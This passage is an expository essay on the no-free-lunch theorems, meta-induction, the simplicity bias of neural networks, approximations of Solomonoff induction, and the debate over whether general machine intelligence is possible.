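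Schurz then argues that ordinary inductive methods have so far had better records than guessing or clairvoyance, so a meta-inductivist should keep using them. This appeal to past success is no longer circular, because the case for meta-induction rests on a proof. By the same reasoning, if learners that prefer simple rules have the best records, a meta-inductivist should keep giving them the most weight.

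This justifies a policy without showing that it will work, because Schurz's theorem limits total regret, which can stay small while every current prediction fails. Suppose a learner that prefers simple rules is right for 1,000 rounds while its only rival is wrong, and then the reverse is true for 100 rounds. The weighted average follows the simplicity learner throughout, so it is wrong in almost all of the last 100 rounds. The guarantee still holds, because the simplicity learner has 1,000 correct predictions and its rival only 100.

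### Wolpert's reply and Schurz's answer

Wolpert responds that meta-induction also turns past data into predictions, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it. Its expected error on the next yes-or-no event, averaged over all targets, is 1/2 however it combines the methods. He reconciles this with the regret bound by treating the bound as a "head-to-head" result, like the comparison of cross-validation with its opposite. Each method in the pool can fall far behind meta-induction, which never falls far behind the best of them. But Wolpert holds that only expected performance matters in conventional Bayesian decision theory, so these differences don't justify preferring one method to another.

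Schurz (2023) argues in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that Wolpert's averages, including the average over all priors, rest on a hidden uniform prior. In the long run, this prior assigns a total probability of zero to the infinitely many sequences on which meta-induction beats inferior methods. Schurz thinks nobody should rule out in advance the only worlds in which intelligent prediction has a chance. He accepts that in the short run, under this prior and a suitable loss function, all methods have the same average regret. He values meta-induction because it does well in regular environments and avoids large losses in irregular ones.

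Schurz has the stronger argument here, even by Bayesian standards. If the uniform prior is correct and the loss is the distance from the true answer, every method has the same expected loss, so using meta-induction does not increase it. If some other prior is correct, meta-induction's expected loss per round exceeds that of the best method in the pool by at most the regret bound. Someone with a definite prior could avoid even this small excess loss by following that prior directly, but few people could write their prior down.

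Wolpert also constructs a case in which meta-induction appears to fail. Cross-validation and anti-cross-validation each choose between two learners, one that predicts the more common training label for every unseen input and one that predicts the less common label. If every training label is 0 and every unseen label is 1, cross-validation chooses the first learner and is always wrong, while anti-cross-validation chooses the second and is always right. Wolpert concludes that no meta-inductive method is sure to succeed whenever any method does.

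Schurz replies that the meta-inductivist in Wolpert's example has no access to anti-cross-validation. With access, its success would approach that of anti-cross-validation wherever anti-cross-validation is the best method. But access is not enough if there is only one training set and no feedback afterwards, because anti-cross-validation then has no record of success to follow. Schurz's defence therefore works when the learner makes predictions one at a time and sees the right answer after each, but it does not rebut Wolpert's example in the setting of the no-free-lunch theorems for learning.

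Wolpert adds that the bounds have little bearing on real science, in which researchers compare only a few theories and rarely switch between them. Comparing fewer theories tightens the bound on regret relative to the best of them, but this guarantee is less useful because the best of three theories may be poor. Infrequent switching is a more serious problem because the proof assumes that the weights are adjusted after every observation.

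### Justifying a method relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald question whether learning needs any general assumption about the world. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who found a logical slip in Hume's argument. Every inductive inference requires some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all require the same one, just as every book has an author but no one person wrote all books. A forecast of flight delays may depend on facts about airports, and a medical diagnosis on facts about a disease, without both depending on the uniformity of nature.

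They apply this to their distinction between data-only algorithms and model-dependent ones, which also take a model from the user. The user of a data-only algorithm must defend its built-in bias on every problem. With a model-dependent algorithm, whether the model suits the problem is a separate question from whether the algorithm makes good use of it. Learning theory can answer the second question without assuming anything about what the world is like in general.

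One standard algorithm picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training examples, and it has a guarantee like the one for cross-validation. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 independent examples from one source, its expected error is at most 1.9 percentage points above that of the best rule in the model. This guarantee justifies choosing the algorithm over one that picks the rule with the most errors, for every model of that size, even if all the rules in it are bad. If the best rule is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the algorithm is guaranteed only to have an expected error of at most 41.9 per cent.

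Bayesian learning has a similar justification. If people's prior expresses what they believe, Bayes' rule gives the predictions with the lowest expected error according to those beliefs. If they choose a prior for convenience, the justification comes from theorems showing that, under weak conditions, a suitable prior leads the learner towards the true source, provided the model contains it.

The model still needs support, which usually comes from earlier inferences with their own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this regress. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds it less troubling than a single enormous assumption that nobody can test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think his view settles the matter, but they note that researchers do argue about particular assumptions rather than about the uniformity of nature. Using another procedure to make the choice does not help. *The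 frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) points out that any procedure for judging whether a framework is adequate is itself one more choice.

The difficulty is greater for general learners, because no person supplies a new model for each problem. If a machine chooses the model from the data, the machine and the algorithm together form a data-only learner with its own bias. One could instead supply a single model that contains every computable predictor and use it for all problems. Bayesian learning with this model is Solomonoff induction. It is justified relative to the model because it predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, which is generality in sense (c).

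### Promises of success and promises of low regret

Suppose that from tomorrow every new label were decided by a coin toss. Schurz's bound and the guarantees that Sterkenburg and Grünwald rely on would still hold, because they compare a learner only with the other methods in its pool or the other rules in its model. All of these methods and rules would be right about half the time. Rathmanner and Hutter's assumption of structure and Giraud-Carrier and Provost's strong assumption would both be false, so neither could guarantee success. Giraud-Carrier and Provost's weak assumption does not guarantee success in any world.

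Experience can therefore justify preferring simple explanations to the available alternatives, at least where feedback keeps arriving. Expecting simple explanations to be right about a new kind of problem requires a further assumption that the new problem resembles the old ones in the way that made simplicity work. People can give good reasons for this assumption in particular cases, such as a shared physical mechanism, but those reasons also rest on past experience.

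## Whether neural networks favour simple functions

The reply to the no-free-lunch theorems requires both that the world's problems have short descriptions and that the learners people use prefer rules with short descriptions. Nobody deliberately builds such a preference into a neural network. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Training changes the weights by *gradient descent*, a series of small steps that reduce the error on the training examples. Large networks can fit even random labels, so a good fit to the examples doesn't explain why these networks often predict new cases well.

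Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) study this puzzle with strings of seven bits in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. There are 128 such strings, and 2¹²⁸ functions (about 3 × 10³⁸) that label each string 0 or 1. After training on 64 of the labelled strings, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit, and most of them mislabel roughly half of the other strings. The network can represent all of these functions, so if it regularly does better than chance on those other strings, it must have an inductive bias.

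### Drawing weights at random

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis introduced a way to measure this bias in 2019. It involves no training. One has to

1. draw every weight at random, for instance from a bell curve;
2. run the network on all 128 inputs and write down the labels as a string of 128 bits;
3. repeat this many times and count how often each string appears.

The share of draws that produce a function f is its probability P(f) under the network's prior. Some functions appear repeatedly, and they tend to be simple. If the prior were uniform, a hundred million draws would almost certainly not produce any function twice.

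Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so the researchers used a measure related to the Lempel-Ziv method of file compression. It reads the string of labels from left to right and counts the new patterns. The rule "copy the first bit" gives 64 0s followed by 64 1s, which contains very few patterns, while a record of coin tosses contains many. With K̃(f) for this measure, the result has the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

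where a and b are constants. The formula is an upper limit. Complex functions must be rare, but a simple function can be rare too.

This tendency hardly changed when the researchers drew the weights from other distributions, which made it look robust. But Mingard and colleagues point out that if nobody can vary the bias towards simple functions, some other property of networks might explain why they predict well.

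### Ordered and chaotic networks

Researchers found a way to vary a network's bias towards simple functions. Each neuron adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. When that curve is the S-shaped tanh, similar inputs lead to similar outputs if the random weights are typically small, but if they are large, the network becomes *chaotic* and small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

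Mingard and colleagues used networks with ten layers of 40 neurons and drew the weights from bell curves with standard deviations from 1 to 8. The preference for simple functions weakened as the standard deviation increased. They then trained the networks with standard deviations of 1 and 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starting points, until each fitted its examples perfectly. The network with a standard deviation of 8 made many more errors on the other 64 inputs when the target was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fitted the examples did no better than chance on any target.

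The chaotic network is still strongly biased towards simple functions. By one estimate, it gives the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. But the average is so small that each of these functions comes up only about three times in 10¹⁴ draws, and complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. This is close to what Mingard and colleagues measured for the network with small weights. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at each level would grow as 2^(0.2K), and functions of complexity 120 would together be about a million times as likely as those of complexity 20. A slightly weaker preference for simple functions can therefore mean that almost all the functions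 a learner produces are complex.

Another experiment shows the effect of the cancellation. The researchers set a ceiling on complexity and discarded every trained network whose function exceeded it. The learner that picks at random among functions that fit the training data made more errors as the ceiling rose above the target's complexity. The network with small weights made about the same number regardless of the ceiling, because it rarely produced needlessly complex functions.

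They could also roughly predict the complexity of the functions that training would reach. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. If it is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, its chance of fitting 64 examples is about one in 850. Multiplying each function's chance of fitting the examples by its prior probability under random weights gave a good match to the complexities that gradient descent reached. In these small networks, training behaves much like drawing random weights until a network fits the examples.

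The evidence from images is less direct, because Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the full prior for networks of the size they used. They trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, and larger initial weights again led to more errors on new images. When they replaced a quarter or half of the digits' labels with wrong ones, the advantage of small weights shrank. Larger weights also make a network more sensitive to small changes in its input, so the comparison doesn't distinguish a preference for short descriptions from a preference for smooth functions.

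### Early evidence from larger models

In experiments published in 2024, Goldblum and colleagues looked for a preference for simplicity in models built for practical use. The best-known of these models, the language model GPT-3, dates from 2020.

One experiment turned tables into images, with a pixel for each column, and trained *convolutional* networks on them. These networks apply the same small filters all over an image, which makes sense for photographs because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. In a table of flight delays, the order of the columns is arbitrary. The trained networks still had short enough descriptions for the Occam bound to account for most of their accuracy on test data. A network designed for photographs can therefore learn other things too, but the bound only limits its error, so the result doesn't show that it learns tables as well as a method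 designed for them.

A second experiment used number sequences generated by *expression trees*, which are formulas built from simple operations. The formula 2i + 1, for example, uses one multiplication and one addition to give 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. In such a small language, one can find the shortest formula for a sequence directly, so the sequence's complexity in that language is known exactly. GPT-3 gave simple sequences exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and larger and better versions of the model showed this preference more strongly.

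GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text in which people count, list dates and do arithmetic, so its preference for simple continuations might come entirely from that training. Goldblum and colleagues therefore repeated the test with GPT-2 networks whose weights were still random. These also favoured continuations that kept the whole sequence simple. This is better evidence of a bias in the design, though a network that tended to repeat earlier numbers would show the same preference.

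Their last experiment combined a small image model with a large one and added a penalty for relying on the large one. With few training examples, both models can fit the data, so the penalty favours the small one. With many, the small model can't fit them all, and the improvement from the large one outweighs the penalty. The combination worked well on both small and large training sets. Because the researchers added the preference for simplicity themselves, the experiment shows that this preference is useful, but not that networks already have it.

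The more controlled tests since then have used much smaller networks, which researchers can sample millions of times or train from nothing.

### Redundant weights

Random weights favour simple functions partly because many different settings of the weights give the same function. Buzaglo and colleagues analysed this in 2024 for wide networks, in the case where a much narrower network could compute the target function.

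Suppose a network has 50 inputs, 100 neurons in its middle layer and a single output, and each weight is either 0 or 1. Each neuron has 50 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so there are 5,100 weights in all. Suppose also that five neurons are enough to compute the target. The wide network computes it whenever five of its neurons have the right 255 weights and the other 95 have outgoing weights of 0. The 4,750 incoming weights of those 95 neurons then have no effect and can take any values. A random draw of the weights therefore produces the target with a probability p of at least 2⁻³⁵⁰, although any one setting of all the weights has a probability of 2⁻⁵¹⁰⁰.

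Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, explain that a learner that draws random weights until a network fits all the examples needs at most 1/p draws on average. It is therefore choosing among about 1/p functions, however many the network could represent, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. In the example, a bound that Mingard and colleagues use limits the error to about 10 per cent after 2,400 examples. A count based on all 5,100 weights would put the number of examples needed at 35,000.

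The extra neurons are cheap but not free. With 1,000 neurons in the middle layer, the target would fix 1,250 weights out of 51,000.

This explanation concerns functions that a small network can compute, a narrower class than functions with short programs. Lin and colleagues' result about multiplication shows the difference. A few lines of code can multiply twenty numbers, but a network with one middle layer and random weights would almost never compute that function.

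### Random weights against gradient descent

If most of the weight settings that fit the examples produce functions that predict well, almost any training method should find one. Chiang and colleagues proposed this *volume hypothesis* in 2022. It would mean that a network's design provides most of its useful bias and gradient descent provides little.

Pakman and colleagues describe two tests that seemed to contradict each other. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 examples from two classes, and found that such networks predicted worse than those trained by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how common good and bad networks are among those that fit much larger training sets. In many cases, the most common kind predicted at least as well as a carefully trained network.

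Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the difference. They used networks in which every weight is +1 or −1. Even the smallest had 75,958 weights, giving 2^75,958 possible settings. That was far too many to try, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count rare states of matter. It changes a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. They could estimate how common each combination is from the amount of steering needed to visit them all equally. The longest run took 645 hours.

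The table gives the smallest network's accuracy on new images. Under "Random sampling", it gives the most common accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training examples perfectly. Blind guessing among the ten classes would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Images | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
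| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Random sampling involves no training in the usual sense, yet a typical setting of the weights that fits 600 digits classifies about three quarters of the others correctly. Under a uniform prior over functions, a typical function that fits the same 600 digits would classify only about a tenth of the others correctly. Most of the improvement over guessing must therefore come from the design of the network and the structure of the data.

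Gradient descent is still considerably more accurate than random sampling. Pakman and colleagues emphasise that its lead generally shrinks as the training set grows, from 30 percentage points to 13.5 for the digits, which partly reconciles the two earlier tests. But the lead grew between 300 and 600 digits in a deeper network, and its advantage does not always shrink when measured by errors instead of accuracy. Random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 digits and 2.2 times as many with 600. For the clothing, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. It is too early to say that gradient descent stops mattering when there are enough data.

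Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network, the volume hypothesis fails if the network is wide compared with its depth and holds if it is deep compared with its width. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives counterexamples to an older idea that the hypothesis draws on, that solutions in broad, flat regions of weight space predict best.

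The volume hypothesis cannot hold for all data, because whether a function predicts well depends on the target. If the labels are coin tosses, a region of weight space that fits the training examples does not predict the other labels, however large the region is. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the preference for simplicity as the more basic fact. Functions that predict well are common among random weights only if the target is a function that random weights tend to produce.

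### What the measures of simplicity measure

None of these experiments measured Kolmogorov complexity. Like the size of any compressed file, a Lempel-Ziv score can only limit it from above.

Changing the programming language can easily shift a string's Kolmogorov complexity by 100 bits or more. The functions in the seven-bit experiments are strings of only 128 bits, so such a shift could reverse the order of almost any two of them. The Lempel-Ziv score avoids this problem by fixing one description method, but the experiments then show only that networks favour functions that are simple by that method. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures, which makes the choice of measure less arbitrary, although none of them is universal.

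The score also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. Swapping the first and fourth input bits doesn't change a function's probability under random weights, because the weights have the same distribution at every position. But it rearranges the 128 labels, which can change their score. The score therefore only partly captures what makes a function more probable under random weights.

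For images, Mingard and colleagues used a different measure of complexity, the *critical sample ratio*, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. It has little to do with program length. A very short program can tell whether an image has an odd number of black pixels, but this rule is among the most complex by the critical sample ratio, because changing any single pixel changes the answer.

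The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the one in the reply to the no-free-lunch theorems. Networks favour functions that are simple by several rough measures, and these include some but not all of the functions with short programs. This may be an advantage, because a bias towards all short programs would be partly wasted on pseudorandom functions, whose short programs no feasible learner could find.

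### Where the preference hurts

Teney and colleagues asked in 2025 whether networks always need a preference for simplicity, and identified tasks on which it is harmful. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that some of all possible tasks must be like this, so it matters more that they include tasks people care about.

Simple rules often succeed for the wrong reason. If every dog in a set of photographs is on grass and every cat is indoors, "green means dog" fits the examples and is much simpler than a rule about the animals. It also passes a test on held-back photographs from the same collection, but fails on photographs of dogs indoors. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a problem like vision, which evolution took millions of years to solve, should arouse suspicion. It proposes a bias against simple solutions for such problems. One of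 its methods trains a small network first and treats that network's success as a sign that the dataset contains a shortcut.

This doesn't refute the general preference for simplicity. If the task includes dogs on sofas, "green means dog" is wrong, and the simplest rule that is right about all the cases may well concern the animals. The learner fails because its training examples don't include those cases. Lattimore and Hutter's learner failed in the same way when it saw only the first eight of sixteen strings.

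A preference for simple functions can also be too strong. Mingard and colleagues note that complex functions then become hard to find even when they are needed to fit the data. They could not test this because they were unable to make their networks much more biased towards simplicity. They also think that much of the recent progress of large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases that arise during training. Their results explain why a network with far more weights than examples can predict at all, but not why one such network predicts better than another.

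### Training on random programs

Researchers can also try to give a network a preference for short programs by training it on the output of such programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs for a universal machine, with limits on length and running time, and trained networks to predict the programs' output one symbol at a time.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* explains why this should work in the ideal case. Let ξ be the mixture of all the programs, each weighted by how often it occurs in training. The average log loss of a predictor ρ on sequences from this mixture is

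H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ)

H(ξ), the entropy of the mixture, is the loss that no predictor can avoid. D(ξ‖ρ), the extra loss from using ρ instead of ξ, is never negative and is 0 only if ρ makes the same predictions as ξ. A network that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore predict as the mixture does. If short programs occur more often in training, the mixture resembles a time-limited version of Solomonoff's predictor.

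Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that this kind of data can train networks "capable of learning universal prediction strategies". Some of what their networks learned transferred to algorithmic tasks they had not been trained on.

One objection is that training data alone cannot determine how a network continues a sequence it has never seen. The counting argument of Ebtekar and colleagues applies to program outputs as much as to any other data. If a network trained on such outputs continues new sequences sensibly, either it had a suitable bias before training or the new sequences resemble the old ones.

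Even with unlimited data, a slightly imperfect network can fail badly. Suppose a certain opening occurs in one training sequence in a million. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* shows that replacing the network's next 10,000 predictions after that opening with coin tosses would raise its average loss by at most 0.01 bits, which is too little to notice. But on a task that always starts with this opening, the network would be useless for 10,000 steps.

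The same paper proves that such failures matter little as long as the network faces the mix of tasks it trained on. If a task can be up to C times as common in use as in training, and the network's extra loss in training is η, then its total squared error is of the order of log C + Cη. Ignoring constants, an η of 0.01 gives a total error of about 20 when C is 1,000 and about 10 billion when C is a trillion. The guarantee is useful only if random programs resemble real data closely enough to keep C small.

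### Letting a network choose the programs

There is now some evidence that they don't. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained one group of networks on programs drawn at random, with shorter programs more likely. In 164 million draws they found sequences that rise by equal steps, but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. If one real sequence in ten were of the missing kinds, C would have to be well over ten million.

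They therefore added a second network, the *generator*, which learns to write programs for the first one, the *learner*. Both start with random weights. In each round,

1. the generator writes a batch of programs in a language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts;
2. a computer runs the programs;
3. the learner trains on predicting their output;
4. the generator gets a reward for each program, according to how useful it was.

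Cowsik and colleagues give a high reward to a program that the learner still has to learn and that builds on what it has learned before. To measure this, they compare the direction in which a new program would change the learner's weights with the direction in which the weights have moved over the second half of training so far. A program the learner has mastered would barely change the weights, and one that prints noise would change them in unrelated directions, so neither earns a high reward. Rewarding programs for being hard to predict would have failed, because the generator could add random numbers to their output.

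Fibonacci sequences appeared by round 512, whereas random drawing would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner was not trained on text, code, images, speech, melodies or DNA, but its predictions on these data improved steadily with more computing power. For most kinds of data, the rate was similar to that of networks trained directly on such data. The networks trained on randomly drawn programs improved much more slowly.

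The learner could also learn new tasks from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. After enough examples, it almost always correctly reversed strings, recalled which items belonged together, and simulated a stack, a simple form of computer memory. When adding numbers, it first copied earlier numbers and then made uncertain predictions. After about four examples it got the lower half of each sum's binary digits right, and after eight it began to get the upper half right. The networks trained on randomly drawn programs showed little of this ability.

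These results count against a simple version of the universal prior as a practical guide. Both groups of networks had access to the same programs, but the group that followed a fixed preference for short ones did far worse. Most short programs print trivial or useless output, and a learner with limited time gains more from programs chosen to suit what it already knows.

A comparison with artificial grammars supports the same conclusion. Cowsik and colleagues trained other networks on sequences from random grammars, chosen because they have the nested structure of sentences. These networks did better than the self-taught learner on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

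The experiment was also small, with fewer than 25 million weights in each network, and it was not quite free of real data. No real data changed the weights, but Cowsik and colleagues used the learner's results on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, and they chose the formula for the reward after trying several. They also accept that such training can never supply particular facts. A network can learn copying, counting and nesting by running programs, but not the capital of France. For each kind of data, they therefore expect the loss of a network trained this way to level off above that of a network trained on the data itself.

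*PRECOCIAL* (2026) deliberately lets evidence from the world help determine the bias. It uses a language model to search for programs whose output prepares a fresh network for later tasks, and judges each program by the network's results on those tasks.

### Language models and Solomonoff induction

Wan and Mei argued in 2025 that large language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues say, more cautiously, that preliminary evidence suggests the most advanced systems roughly approximate it.

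There are good reasons to see a resemblance between language models and Solomonoff induction. Language models train on log loss, the same score used in Solomonoff's guarantee, and they predict one symbol at a time. They can adapt to a new pattern within a single input, as Solomonoff's mixture does when it shifts weight to the programs that fit the data. GPT-3's preference for sequences with short formulas is also consistent with the resemblance.

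But a model with a low log loss is close to the mixture that generated its training data. For a language model, this is a mixture of the things people write, not of all programs weighted by length. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that more computing power lets a model solve the same prediction problem more accurately but does not change the problem. It attributes the structure in Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks to the program outputs that people chose as training data, rather than to the training itself, which was ordinary.

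Language models also fall short of Solomonoff induction on pseudorandom data. If a 2,000-bit program generated millions of pseudorandom bits, Solomonoff's predictor would have a total loss of at most about 2,000 bits, while a language model without the key would have a loss of about one bit per bit of data. Language models therefore approximate, at best, a version of Solomonoff induction with a strict time limit.

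Even that claim means little without more detail because, as Sterkenburg objects, any computable method counts as an approximation on some universal machine. Testing the claim would require naming a machine and a time limit in advance. One could then run short programs whose output is unlikely to occur in any training text, and check whether a model's total loss on each sequence stays close to the length of the program that produced it. GPT-3's results on expression trees are a first step, but many of the simplest sequences, such as the odd numbers, are common in ordinary text.

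## Whether the theorems rule out general machine intelligence

Some researchers conclude from the no-free-lunch theorems that no machine can have general intelligence. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that "general" intelligence does not exist because, according to the theorem, no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). The deep learning researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Blake Richards have made similar arguments.

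The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No learner does better than chance, or better than every other learner, across all possible problems.
2. A general intelligence would have to do so.
3. Therefore, there can be no general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 is a theorem under the usual conditions on loss functions and unseen inputs. The dispute is about premise 2, which is true for some meanings of "general" and false for others.

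If "general" means either (a) best on every problem or (b) better than chance on every problem, then premise 2 is true by definition and the argument succeeds. But the argument then also rules out general intelligence in people, and even in an imaginary being with unlimited memory and time, because the theorems don't depend on any limit on computation.

Premise 2 is false if "general" means (c) nearly as good as any computable predictor, or (d) good on the range of problems that arise in our world, because neither requires success on every possible problem. Putnam's diagonal argument does show that no computer can be general in sense (c), but it isn't a no-free-lunch theorem.

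Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are closest to (d). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) collects several. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do almost any cognitive task people can. Only Legg and Hutter's definition explicitly covers all computable environments, but their measure is not a uniform average over them.

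Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, reject the definitions based on human abilities because these abilities are too narrow to be called "general". To the objection that this is only a quarrel about a word, they reply that words matter when they name a field's goal. A field that aims to match people may neglect useful tasks that no person can do. This is a fair reason to choose another name, but it doesn't show that any kind of machine intelligence is impossible.

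The goal they propose instead is more demanding than most of the definitions they reject. A system with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Many people would call such a system an AGI. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes a similar forecast from LeCun himself, who expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent".

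### From one problem to many

In the longer excerpt of his essay in *Wisdom Of The Week* (2017), Chollet also concludes that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, it can be understood only with respect to a specific problem.

The theorem doesn't support this. Suppose a learner in the three-bit problem assumes that the label always matches one particular bit or its opposite. Six functions fit this description, and the labels of the five inputs from 000 to 100 are enough to tell them apart, so the learner predicts the other three labels correctly for all six. Its average accuracy on the remaining 250 functions is 48.8 per cent, whatever it predicts when no rule of this kind fits. The six problems it is good at share a structure, so we can describe them without listing them individually.

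The same example answers a remark by Richards. In a 2022 podcast interview quoted in *Response to Blake Richards*, he says that any learning algorithm is good at some things and bad at others, unless it is a jack of all trades that is mediocre at everything. The learner in the example is perfect on six problems and only slightly worse than chance on the rest. Richards himself adds that the theorem covers many bizarre tasks nobody needs, and that no proof covers the tasks people care about. His doubts about those tasks rest on experience with neural networks.

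Chollet also makes an empirical claim, that every intelligent system we know of is highly specialised. His examples are programs that play Go or sort images into fixed categories, and the octopus, whose intelligence is specialised for the way an octopus lives. The no-free-lunch theorems don't imply this claim, and it could be true even if nobody had proved them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed both claims in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that the human brain works much better than other primates' brains in an extremely broad set of environments, including many that natural selection did not prepare it for. People can function on the Moon because it resembles the Earth deeply enough for past experience to remain a guide. They would do badly in a universe whose future had no compactly describable relation to its past, but nobody is building AI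 in such a universe. MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and its use in this debate "not a promising sign".

Yudkowsky's reply is effective against the argument from the theorem because it describes generality in sense (d). It assumes that our world is orderly, which the theorems cannot establish and Hume's problem makes hard to justify. But Chollet makes the same assumption whenever he expects an octopus to remain good at living as an octopus.

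*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the theorems uninteresting because we don't need an intelligence that performs well in all environments, only in most of them. If "most" refers to a count of possible environments, the theorems rule out that kind of intelligence too. For example, with two possible labels and 1,000 unseen inputs, any learner labels more than 55 per cent of those inputs correctly for fewer than one in a thousand of the functions that fit its training examples. "Most" has to refer to the environments people are likely to meet, so the argument depends on the claim that these have something in common.

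### LeCun's brain and Hassabis's Turing machine

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun gave what he called a "quasi mathematical demonstration" that human intelligence is not general. About a million nerve fibres lead from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is on or off, there are 2^(1,000,000) patterns. A yes-or-no question about these patterns is a function that assigns one bit to each, so there are 2^(2^(1,000,000)) such questions. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of them, and LeCun infers that people are "ridiculously specialized".

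A device whose settings take up B bits can compute at most 2ᴮ different functions, one for each possible setting. To be able to compute every yes-or-no function of n bits, it therefore needs at least 2ⁿ bits of settings. For a black-and-white picture of 15 by 20 pixels, n is 300, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. This limit applies to every physical object. If a machine had to be able to compute all these functions to count as general, a thermostat, an octopus and any future computer would all be specialised, so this standard cannot help us compare them.

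Almost all the functions the cortex cannot compute are also ones nobody could describe. They are the incompressible problems that dominate the no-free-lunch average. The conversation turns to Kolmogorov complexity at this point, with the remark that every integer is random except those one can write down.

LeCun makes a better argument in the same interview. People describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, and treat the rest of what its molecules do as heat. He suggests that the motion of the molecules may have a strong structure that people are not equipped to perceive. If so, our world contains solvable problems that people cannot notice, and people are less general in sense (d) than they believe. That would be a reason to build machines with different blind spots. The theorems neither support nor contradict his suggestion.

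He also imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its fibres in a random but fixed order. The visual cortex connects mainly neighbouring points, and neighbouring points of the scene would arrive far apart, so he is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other children. This illustrates a real kind of specialisation, but not an inevitable one. A random order of a million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits to specify, so the scrambling would add at most about that much to the bound on the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor. That is the raw content of nineteen images. The child would have difficulty because the wiring of the cortex does not suit scrambled images and because the child lacks the computing power to work out the order.

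In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on another podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense because it is meant to describe human intelligence, which is highly specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

Hassabis accepted that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the target distribution it is learning. But he held that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In his view, human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines.

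The distinction between general and universal intelligence is useful because it separates (d) from more ambitious ideals, but the appeal to Turing machines doesn't support it well. A new laptop with nothing installed is also universal in Turing's sense, but it cannot learn anything. If "can learn anything computable" means that one fixed learning program eventually detects every computable pattern, Putnam's argument refutes it, however much time, memory and data the program has. If it means only that, for every computable pattern, the machine could run some program that predicts it, the claim is true but leaves open how the machine would find that program.

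Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, limits on memory, time and attention mean people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They add that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. The argument from limits repeats the counting argument and has the same weakness. The point about blind spots is better, since people's own sense of how general they are is poor evidence.

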